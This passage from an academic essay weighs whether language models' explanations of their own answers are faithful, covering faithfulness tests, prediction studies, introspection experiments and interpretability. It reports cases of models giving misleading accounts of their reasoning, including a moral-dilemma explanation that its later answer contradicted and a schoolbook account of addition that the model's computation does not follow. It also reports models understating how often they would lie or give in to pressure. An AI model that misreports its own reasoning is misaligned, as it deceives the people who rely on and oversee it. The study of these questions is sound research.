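which is 0.70 here. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the effect and whether the explanation mentions the word.

This changes which explanations look best. By the older test, Llama 2 70B's explanations were unfaithful least often on a set of commonsense questions, at 24%, compared with 29% on questions about pairs of sentences. By the new test, they scored only 0.08 on the commonsense questions and 0.41 on the sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned influential and unimportant words almost equally often.

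Siegel and colleagues are right that behavior can reveal something about a process. But the fact that the model's answer depends on "joyous" is also a fact about how the model would have answered without that word, so a defender of the identity claim can accept their whole argument. They successfully defend the tests for explanations that only name the inputs that made a difference, but in doing so they largely concede that the faithfulness of those explanations is a matter of behavior.

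This test does not help with explanations that describe steps. If a tester changes the 45-year-old's age to 60, both screening programs still return "no" because his cholesterol is normal. The tester would conclude that his age made no difference and count "his age decided it" as unfaithful, although it accurately describes the age-first program. Changing age and cholesterol together would show that either was enough for a "no," but not which one the program had used.

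### When the measure follows something else

A test's result may also depend on something other than faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They took a high rate of matching answers as a sign that the reasoning was post-hoc and so probably unfaithful.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of open models. They found that some small models kept the same answer mainly because they favored a particular letter. A model that always chooses A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, whatever its reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the original measure by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options.

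The corrected measure correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so models that did better on the questions looked less faithful. But an accurate model may use the same information internally whether or not it writes the steps down, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the steps were false. Bentham and colleagues therefore advise against using this measure to judge faithfulness.

The original measure had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), and some of the corrected measure's correlation with accuracy may come from the correction itself. If a model knows every answer without written reasoning, shuffling four options leaves its answer at the same letter a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. A model that always chooses A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1. The correction removes the effect of favoring a letter,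 but it also raises a model's score for knowing the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar problem. It tested several measures on two models already ranked by how openly they stated what influenced their answers. One measure, based on how much the answer changes when the reasoning is removed, ranked the more faithful model lower.

Researchers could judge the tests more easily if they knew in advance which explanations were faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, arranged this by altering what a model treats as true. For example, one version might treat Berlin as the capital of France and another London. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the Berlin version, so a good test should score it higher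 for that version.

Across two models and four tasks, none of the seven tests consistently beat the 50% expected from guessing. On fact-checking questions, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with one model, but only 28% of the time with the other. A test that paraphrases the reasoning was the most reliable, and did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Tests that only pass or fail an explanation scored close to zero, probably because they usually gave both explanations the same result and ties counted as failures.

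The benchmark may be partly to blame. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava tried to alter the model's beliefs by putting new facts in the prompt, and their checks suggest that this often failed on the analogy task. Their paired versions are also less alike than the screening programs, since anyone could tell them apart by asking for the capital of France. But if a test can't pick out the right explanation when the versions are this easy to tell apart, it is unlikely to do so when the differences are harder to see.

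Researchers can also intervene on the model itself, for example by making it unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. The intervention is internal, but researchers still measure an output, and the test can cover only knowledge stated in the reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do better on one test at a time and then gave them the others. In 47 of 55 comparisons, training on the unlearning test improved scores on tests that alter the text, while training on one way of corrupting the text improved scores on another in only 96 of 144.

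The tests are therefore related, but a model that does well on one may do badly on another. Sun recommends reporting them as a family of measures. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reaches a similar view by examining how cue tests are graded.

### Better tests or more consistent models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the existing tests do not suit self-explanations, because the three assumptions fail for language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so different outputs need not mean different models or methods. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar to the model. A model may also rely on what it learned in training and ignore the passage it is given. Some models still classify the sentiment of a text after researchers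 delete every word that expresses sentiment.

These are good reasons to run the tests more carefully, but not to abandon them. Researchers can repeat each question many times, or compare probabilities as Siegel and colleagues do. If a comma changes the diagnosis, that is useful to know about the model. And if a model says that certain words decided its answer but gives the same answer without them, its explanation is probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

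Herrewijnen and colleagues would also like researchers to ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning whether they help people make better decisions. But they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so someone still has to find out which explanations are faithful.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to be self-consistent. Developers usually score each response separately, but many failures show up only when someone compares responses. Suppose a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis. The developer changes the age and asks again. A consistency score φ is 0 if the new diagnosis fits the original explanation and −1 if it does not. Training can then maximize

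L + λ × (average φ),

where L is the usual training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts.

A model can improve its consistency score by describing its diagnoses more accurately or by changing its diagnoses to fit its descriptions. The second could be dangerous in a hospital, because a model that gave age too much weight to match its description of age as decisive would be more consistent but worse at diagnosis. A model could also improve its score by giving vague answers that never contradict each other. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine consistency training with ordinary training for useful answers. They cite evidence that consistency training can make some models more inclined to agree with users, and they accept that consistency does not guarantee honesty. They hope that deception becomes harder to keep up as a model has to be consistent across more situations.

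If this training works, physicians will be able to predict more from what a model says about itself. But once a developer has trained a model on a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the model's explanations are faithful in general. Since gains on one test often fail to carry over to another, a hospital should check the model with tests that the developer did not use in training.

### What a behavioral test can rule out

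Jacovi and Goldberg observe that faithfulness is much easier to disprove than to prove. If a model generates an explanation that a patient's sex had no effect on its diagnosis, but changing only the sex reliably changes the diagnosis, that explanation is false. One well-checked case like this disproves the claim that a method of explanation is always faithful, whereas proving the claim would require checking a vast number of cases, perhaps every possible input. They would instead judge faithfulness for one model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs.

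Even testing every possible input could not distinguish between two accounts that predict the same outputs. This hardly matters to a physician who only wants correct diagnoses, and she can trust both screening programs equally. It matters more when the contract concerns the grounds for a decision. Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone who has a low income or belongs to a certain ethnic group. Tests on wealthier applicants would expose the discrimination, but they could not show whether the program had refused a poor applicant from that group because of his ethnicity or had stopped after checking his income.

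The steps also matter when someone modifies the system. Zhong and colleagues altered their networks so that each used only one circle of numbers. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for numbers at certain distances from each other, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Someone could have predicted this difference from knowing how each network added, but not from a complete list of the networks' original answers.

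A defender of the identity claim could reply that behavior includes everything a system would do after any possible change to its internal parts. This definition would cover the altered networks, but it would also make the claim much less interesting. Someone who knows how a system would respond to every such change already knows a great deal about how it works, whereas the skeptic began with only a record of outputs.

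## Whether explanations tell more than behavior does

Testing directly whether explanations add anything to observed behavior requires two observers who both know how a model has behaved, only one of whom has also read its explanations. If the explanations are redundant, both observers should predict the model's next actions equally well. Predicting a model's answer is not the same as judging whether it is right, but it helps. A physician who expects the model to change its diagnosis if the patient were ten years older can ask whether medicine supports that change.

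### Guessing the next answer

Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test. A model answers a question about a patient and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, reads the question and the answer and guesses what the first model will answer about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria, which should help an observer guess better.

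They call their measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀).

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The predictor gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. An NSG of 100% would mean the predictor always guesses correctly once it has the explanation. An NSG of zero would mean explanations don't help, and a negative NSG would mean they make the guesses worse.

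The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might quit, personal income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations helped most with diabetes (43%) and least with the moral dilemmas (6%).

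Some of the remaining errors came from randomness in the model's answers, not from its explanations. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%. Predictors who saw the model's explanations reached 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

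About 15% of the smallest model's explanations misled all five predictors, compared with 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have expected it to go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

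Outside this case, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that explanations go wrong mainly where the real reason would be embarrassing. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in sex, race or age. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A physician therefore has reason to doubt explanations about non-sensitive subjects too.

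### Explanations written by outsiders

Any sensible remark about heart disease might help a predictor, no matter who wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access, an advantage over outside observers in describing their own workings. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with outsiders' explanations | Outsiders' share of the gain |
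|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG higher than outsiders' explanations, which still produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. The advantage is smaller when measured in accuracy. For a predictor that starts at 70% accuracy, three points of NSG add 0.9 of a percentage point, or nine more correct guesses in 1,000.

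Most of this supports the skeptic's view. The outside models were explaining their own answers and had no access to the model being predicted, so they probably helped by supplying reasons that many models share. A more careful predictor might have thought of those reasons without help. But the advantage of self-explanations appeared in all five model families, was too consistent to be chance, and persisted when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model drawing on its own reasoning text, though the Gemma 3 models, which write no such text, had an advantage too.

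Mayne and colleagues show that a model's self-explanation adds something to a single answer and general knowledge. They also conclude that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the outsiders never saw the model's past behavior. An outsider that had read 200 of the model's earlier diagnoses might have noticed that it gives unusual weight to age, and might then have explained the new diagnosis better than the model did. The study therefore doesn't refute the redundancy claim, which is about everything people have observed.

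An earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues gave the outsider more information. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. The first model still predicted itself more accurately than the second did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that this may be privileged access, but points out that the model could have it without examining its own reasoning. It could have computed internally what it would answer and then reported that. A physician using such a model could learn what it would answer about another patient without learning why it would give that answer.

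Positive results are hard to interpret without an outsider for comparison. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models, from about one billion to over 70 billion parameters, explain themselves by example. Each model classified a film review as positive or negative, changed the text as little as possible so that its own verdict would flip, and then classified the new version. (A second task used pairs of sentences.) The share of verdicts that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

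But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip almost any competent classifier's verdict, so a model can succeed at this task by understanding film reviews, without knowing anything specific to itself. A more informative test would be whether a model's edits flip its own verdicts more often than they flip other models'. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that prompting can improve only how the edits look. When they told models to identify the key evidence first and then change it, the edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but flipped fewer verdicts.

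### What human readers gain

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people a similar prediction task. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. The volunteers made predictions first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

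The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. There were only 100 predictions for each of the seven kinds of follow-up question, so a difference this small could be chance. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If a physician's trust in a diagnosis also grows with little or no improvement in predicting what the model will do, very little of that growth is warranted.

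The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned that lunch programs serve eligible students, and a reader correctly applied that condition to the next question. Another made a memorable comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison had no bearing on the model's answer to the next question, which was about police officers, but a reader relied on it and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

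Explanations helped language models far more than they helped people on the same kind of task. They improved a weaker model's score by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, though part of this gain probably came from the models abstaining less often. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted well without explanations. A skeptic would expect this, since explanations add less when an observer can already infer more from behavior and general knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as justifications written after the answer.

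### Training models to explain themselves

A model may have information about itself that its ordinary explanations leave out. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to report it. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered exam questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A." A model then had to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Before training, Qwen got this exactly right for only 8.9% of its own answers, partly because it hardly ever predicted a change. After training, it got 83.4% right. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's answers, got 58.1% right.

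This is stronger evidence against the redundancy claim than the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, because here the outside model, Llama, had a record of Qwen's behavior. Llama had learned from many examples of how hints affected Qwen's answers, but Qwen still did 25 points better on new questions. Qwen's advantage doesn't seem to come only from being the better model, because Llama-3.1-8B was better than Qwen at describing its own internal features.

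In another task, the researchers took part of the network's internal activity while it processed "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while the network was completing "Paris is the capital of." A model then had to predict whether and how the output would change. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama.

Singh and colleagues doubt that such results demonstrate introspection, because the advantage may come from architecture. A model has to take part of a network's internal activity as input to describe it. A copy of the network already works in the format of that activity, but a different network has to learn to translate it.

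Some of Li and colleagues' own figures support this objection. Llama-3-8B described the internal features of a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Llama-3.1-8B described its own, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first taught it the translation. The scores apparently depended on having similar internals, and being the same model was just one way to have them. The objection is weaker for the exam hints, where both models received only text and the gap was widest.

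That gap might be specific to planted hints, however. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. They looked instead for puzzling behavior in more natural conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b." Training a model to predict how such edits would affect it improved its predictions about new cases. But an outsider might learn as much from the same training, and Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that the model has privileged access.

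Training also raises the question of whether a model is describing itself or just repeating what its trainers told it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to separate the two. They first recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue, and wrote correct explanations of those changes. Then they trained the model to produce the explanations, with a penalty for letting its other answers drift:

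training loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift in the answers,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answers drifted a little anyway, so some of the explanations it had learned from were no longer true of it.

In these cases, the trained model could give the outdated explanation or describe what it now did. It described its current behavior 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral disputes from Reddit, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Nobody had given it any examples of the new behavior. When the researchers removed the penalty and the answers drifted further, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

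To look for a cause inside the network, Guo and colleagues also replaced its internal activity at many points and measured the effect on its answers and on its explanations. The two effects were closely correlated (r = 0.89), which suggests that the explanations drew on much of the same computation as the answers. In the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53.

This matters when a company updates a model that a hospital uses. If the model's explanations reflect the update, they could reveal something that the hospital's old record can't, but the hospital would still need new tests to find out whether they do. Even in this favorable setting, explanations of refusals still gave the outdated account in more than a third of the cases where the two conflicted.

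### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model can describe itself correctly by drawing on what it has learned about language models in general. One example researchers have argued over is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan suggested in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a model can introspect in a modest sense if its temperature causes it to report that temperature accurately. For example, a model might write a rather wild sentence and infer from it that its temperature is high.

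Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that fails this test to a patient who reads a thermometer that someone else used on her and announces that she has a fever. She is right, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

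In one experiment, four models were asked to write factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to report whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance.

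Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report because it affects word choice only after the network has calculated the words' probabilities. A model that fails to detect it may still have access to what drives its diagnoses. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another finding by Song and colleagues that is closer to the physician's problem. The researchers compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did, even though its own network had produced those probabilities.

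*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found much the same for broader questions about conduct. Across nine evaluations, models predicted how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. Their predictions were just as accurate when the questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behavior at least as well as its own predictions did. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. So a hospital that asks a model how often it would give in to a senior colleague will probably learn how such models tend to behave, with the bad behavior understated.

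Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments that had seemed to show that models can detect their own internal states. In one, researchers gave a model false information, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured internally how strongly the false answer competed with the true one. They sorted the results into three classes and had the model predict the class from examples. On one version of the task, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier was right 50% of the time, though it received only representations of the names involved and had no access to the model's later processing.

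Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can detect "injected thoughts." Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had found that Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had added the pattern for a concept to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B, given a choice of three labels, called real injections "injection" 40% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38% of the time. It may have been responding to a general sign that something was unusual.

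These experiments don't rule out privileged access, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that such access is possible for some tasks in favorable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. A physician therefore can't assume that a model has privileged access to why it made a diagnosis just because some model had such access for exam hints.

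### An observer who can keep asking

Even real privileged access may disappear if outside observers can question the model without limit. Singh and colleagues make this point about a study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose homes, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes of the options. The model learned from 5,000 example choices and never saw the weights. The researchers then asked the model how much it weighed each attribute. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, and further training raised this to 0.74.

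The model could not have produced these reports from common sense, since the weights were random and untrained models' guesses were almost unrelated to them. But Plunkett and colleagues calculated the weights from the model's choices, so anyone who can collect enough choices can do the same without the reports.

The same applies to the heart-disease model. The patient's description contains nine features. If each had only one alternative value, 45 other patients would differ from him in one or two features (9 in one and 36 in two). A physician who ran the model on all 45 would already know, apart from any randomness, the answers that the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues had to guess. No explanation could improve her predictions. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a model can run an edited prompt instead of predicting its effect.

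This defense changes the redundancy claim, which was about behavior that people have already observed. The 45 answers are new observations made for the purpose, and any prediction is redundant once its outcome has been observed. If the physician has only one answer, one explanation and an ordinary track record, she can still learn something about the other 45 patients from the explanation.

Song and colleagues' definition is useful here because it accounts for the resources used. A one-sentence explanation takes little more computation than the diagnosis itself, while 45 further diagnoses take about 45 times as much. For nine features, that is still manageable, and a hospital with enough computing capacity should prefer the reruns, which show directly what the model does. With 20 features, there would be 210 similar patients. If the model reads a ten-page medical history, nobody can list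 all the features that might matter, and an explanation could save a great deal of searching. However, Mayne and colleagues mostly used short descriptions and yes-or-no answers, and they regard longer written answers as an open problem for their method.

Nearly all these studies judge explanations by how well they predict behavior. The main exception is the part of Li and colleagues' study that compares descriptions with a network's internal activity. Predicting behavior is the right test of the redundancy claim, but it can't show whether the identity claim is true. An explanation of either screening program could have an NSG of 100% even if it was wrong about which factor the program checks first.

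## Looking inside the system instead of asking it

A programmer who wants to know whether a screening program checks age or cholesterol first can read its code instead of inferring the order from its answers or relying on someone's description. This kind of inspection seems to avoid the skeptic's argument, which assumes that users see only an explanation of the process and never the process itself. But methods of explaining AI systems differ greatly in how much they reveal, and some popular ones don't examine the system's internals at all.

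### Summaries of behavior

LIME explains a diagnosis using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

Suppose someone applies LIME to the 45-year-old man with normal cholesterol, for whom both screening programs output "no." Changing or keeping his age and cholesterol gives four versions of him, and the output becomes "yes" only if both change. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting formula gives each factor a weight of 0.5. If each change makes a version count a quarter as much, both weights fall to 0.2. Either way, the two programs get the same formula, even though one never read the man's cholesterol and the other never read his age.

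The identity claim is therefore true of LIME and of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, because both describe only how the model's answers vary. A physician can still learn something from them that isn't in the track record, since every altered copy is a new observation. But this information comes from running the model again, not from examining how it works.

Post-hoc explanations can also summarize behavior badly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. It also cites studies finding that many methods give unstable explanations, and that computing explanations both simple and faithful is intractable for most models. Oh still defends these methods for scientific work, because a researcher often wants to learn about a disease rather than the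 model, and even an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis to test on patients. This defense is reasonable, but it means that most of the justification for believing the hypothesis comes from the tests.

A common way to make a saliency map is to work backward through a network's internals and calculate how sensitive its output is to each pixel. In the simplest version, the map still describes the network's behavior, because it shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two networks that gave identical outputs for every possible picture would have identical maps, no matter how differently they worked inside.

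In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of trained networks with maps of networks that had the same design but random weights. Some methods produced strikingly similar maps for both. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes when someone randomizes the weights can't show what the trained network learned. If a dermatologist trusts a skin cancer classifier because its map outlines the lesion, but the map would look the same with random weights, it gives her no more reason to trust the classifier than a polished interface would.

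### Agreement between methods

Adebayo's check could expose bad maps but couldn't show that any map was correct. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with the one they are testing, which *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls the ground-truth problem. Schuster and Boge propose two requirements that a trustworthy explanation should still meet.

Explanation method robustness concerns a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases (each an input with the model's output), X is the explanation and d is a measure of difference, the first half of the requirement is

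if d(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ,

where ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the context. The second half reverses both inequalities. Explanatory robustness concerns several methods with the same goal. They should agree about the same case, but not so indiscriminately that they would also agree about very different ones. Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish the robustness of each method first and only then compare methods, because unreliable methods may agree by accident.

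Popular methods often fail. The maps that stayed similar when the weights were randomized violate the second half of the first requirement, since a trained network and a random one are very different models. Other researchers shifted all the input values by a constant in a way that didn't affect a network's predictions, but several kinds of saliency map still changed. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

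Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but passing them is harder to interpret. Suppose LIME and SHAP each identify the most important of nine features 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other eight features, they will be right about 98% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they will still be right only 70% of the time when they agree. They probably share some mistakes, because both methods test the model on artificial inputs, such as a patient with an impossible combination of symptoms, and a model may respond strangely to those. Measuring the 70% would also require cases where someone already knew the right explanation. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, and leave open how closely the two are related.

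Schuster and Boge's requirements also depend on what makes two models similar. They suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs, but by that measure the two screening programs are the same model. A method that correctly gave "age first" for one and "cholesterol first" for the other would then count as unreliable. They allow that some comparisons may also need to consider architecture, and this is clearly such a case.

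### Tracing a computation

Mechanistic interpretability comes much closer to examining the system directly. In their 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues define it as research that examines a network's internal parts and intervenes on them to find out what causes what. By this definition, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are not mechanistic, because they identify which inputs matter but not the computation that leads from the inputs to the answer.

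Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in the model usually responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a more readable substitute with 30 million "features," many of which respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the answer, then removed the minor connections and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or replaced features in Claude itself.

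For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answers "Austin." The diagram of its internal steps suggested that it first represents Texas and then finds the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento." If it had memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California.

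Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. It appears to use two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the diagram doesn't show Claude using it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through training that favored whatever produced right answers.

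Nobody could have found this mistake by checking the sum, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. The explanation fits Claude's answer but not its computation, so the case counts against the identity claim. A defender could reply that the two methods would produce different errors. For example, if the rough estimate failed, Claude might get the last digit right and the tens wrong. That is possible, but a model that always adds correctly makes no errors to study, and its explanation would be just as false.

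Each explanation in the example also seems to meet only one of the two conditions for intrinsic trust. The schoolbook explanation matches a user's idea of good addition but misdescribes the process. The two-path account seems to describe the process correctly, though few users would have thought of it as good addition. Jacovi and colleagues warn that accurate, easily understood information can still be irrelevant to what a user wants to know about a system's reasoning. A bookkeeper who learns about the two paths may not know whether to trust Claude's sums more or less.

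In medicine, the internal steps can be closer to what an expert would expect. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. An obstetrician can recognize this as sensible reasoning, and the evidence for it comes from Claude's internal features rather than its own description.

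This was a textbook case, however. With a man who had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and the diagram didn't show whether it had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words took a person a few hours, so a busy physician can't do this herself.

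### What an intervention adds

A skeptic can object that researchers who suppress a feature and watch the answer change are still observing behavior. Lindsey and colleagues even regard the effects on Claude's outputs as their most important evidence. One reason is that their method of intervening guarantees some of the effects on other features, so seeing those effects confirms nothing.

The skeptic is right that this evidence still comes from observed outputs, but changing an internal step can distinguish between processes that ordinarily behave identically. Suppose a programmer inserts an instruction that halts a screening program whenever it reaches the cholesterol check. For the 45-year-old with normal cholesterol, the age-first program will still answer "no" because it never reaches that check, while the cholesterol-first program will halt. The programmer has observed only an output,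 but she now knows which check came first, which she could not have learned by testing the intact programs.

Interventions can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Claude refuses to answer when asked which sport an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names that seemed to contribute to the refusal. But when they activated those features in a question about Michael Jordan, Claude did not refuse. In this and other experiments, they had to change the features by much more than they naturally vary to get an interesting effect. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

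A more serious worry is that several explanations may pass every intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computes "exclusive or," which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one statement is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true and the second false, or the second true and the first false.

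Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate procedures, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. When they instead began by looking for parts of the network that could perform the task alone, they found many, each with several valid interpretations. The standard tests of mechanistic interpretability therefore could not identify a single correct explanation, even with complete access to a tiny network.

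This result weakens the addition case somewhat. The diagram and the experiments support the view that the two paths contribute to Claude's answer, but they do not rule out something like carrying elsewhere in the network, especially since the diagram leaves out much of the computation.

The tests don't determine which simplified description of a network's calculation is correct, but this doesn't mean there is no fact about how the network works. Anyone with the file can see every weight and reproduce every step. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways for an explanation to be wrong. A harder task would rule out more candidate explanations, though a larger network would also contain far more places to find a match.

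Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria that fewer explanations would meet, or they could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that helps people predict and control the network. The second would bring mechanistic interpretability close to the identity claim, because whether an explanation was right would depend only on how the network behaves, including when someone alters it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove a fault, but it is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to know whether a lender's program refused him because of his ethnicity, since two explanations could predict equally well and still differ on whether ethnicity was the reason.

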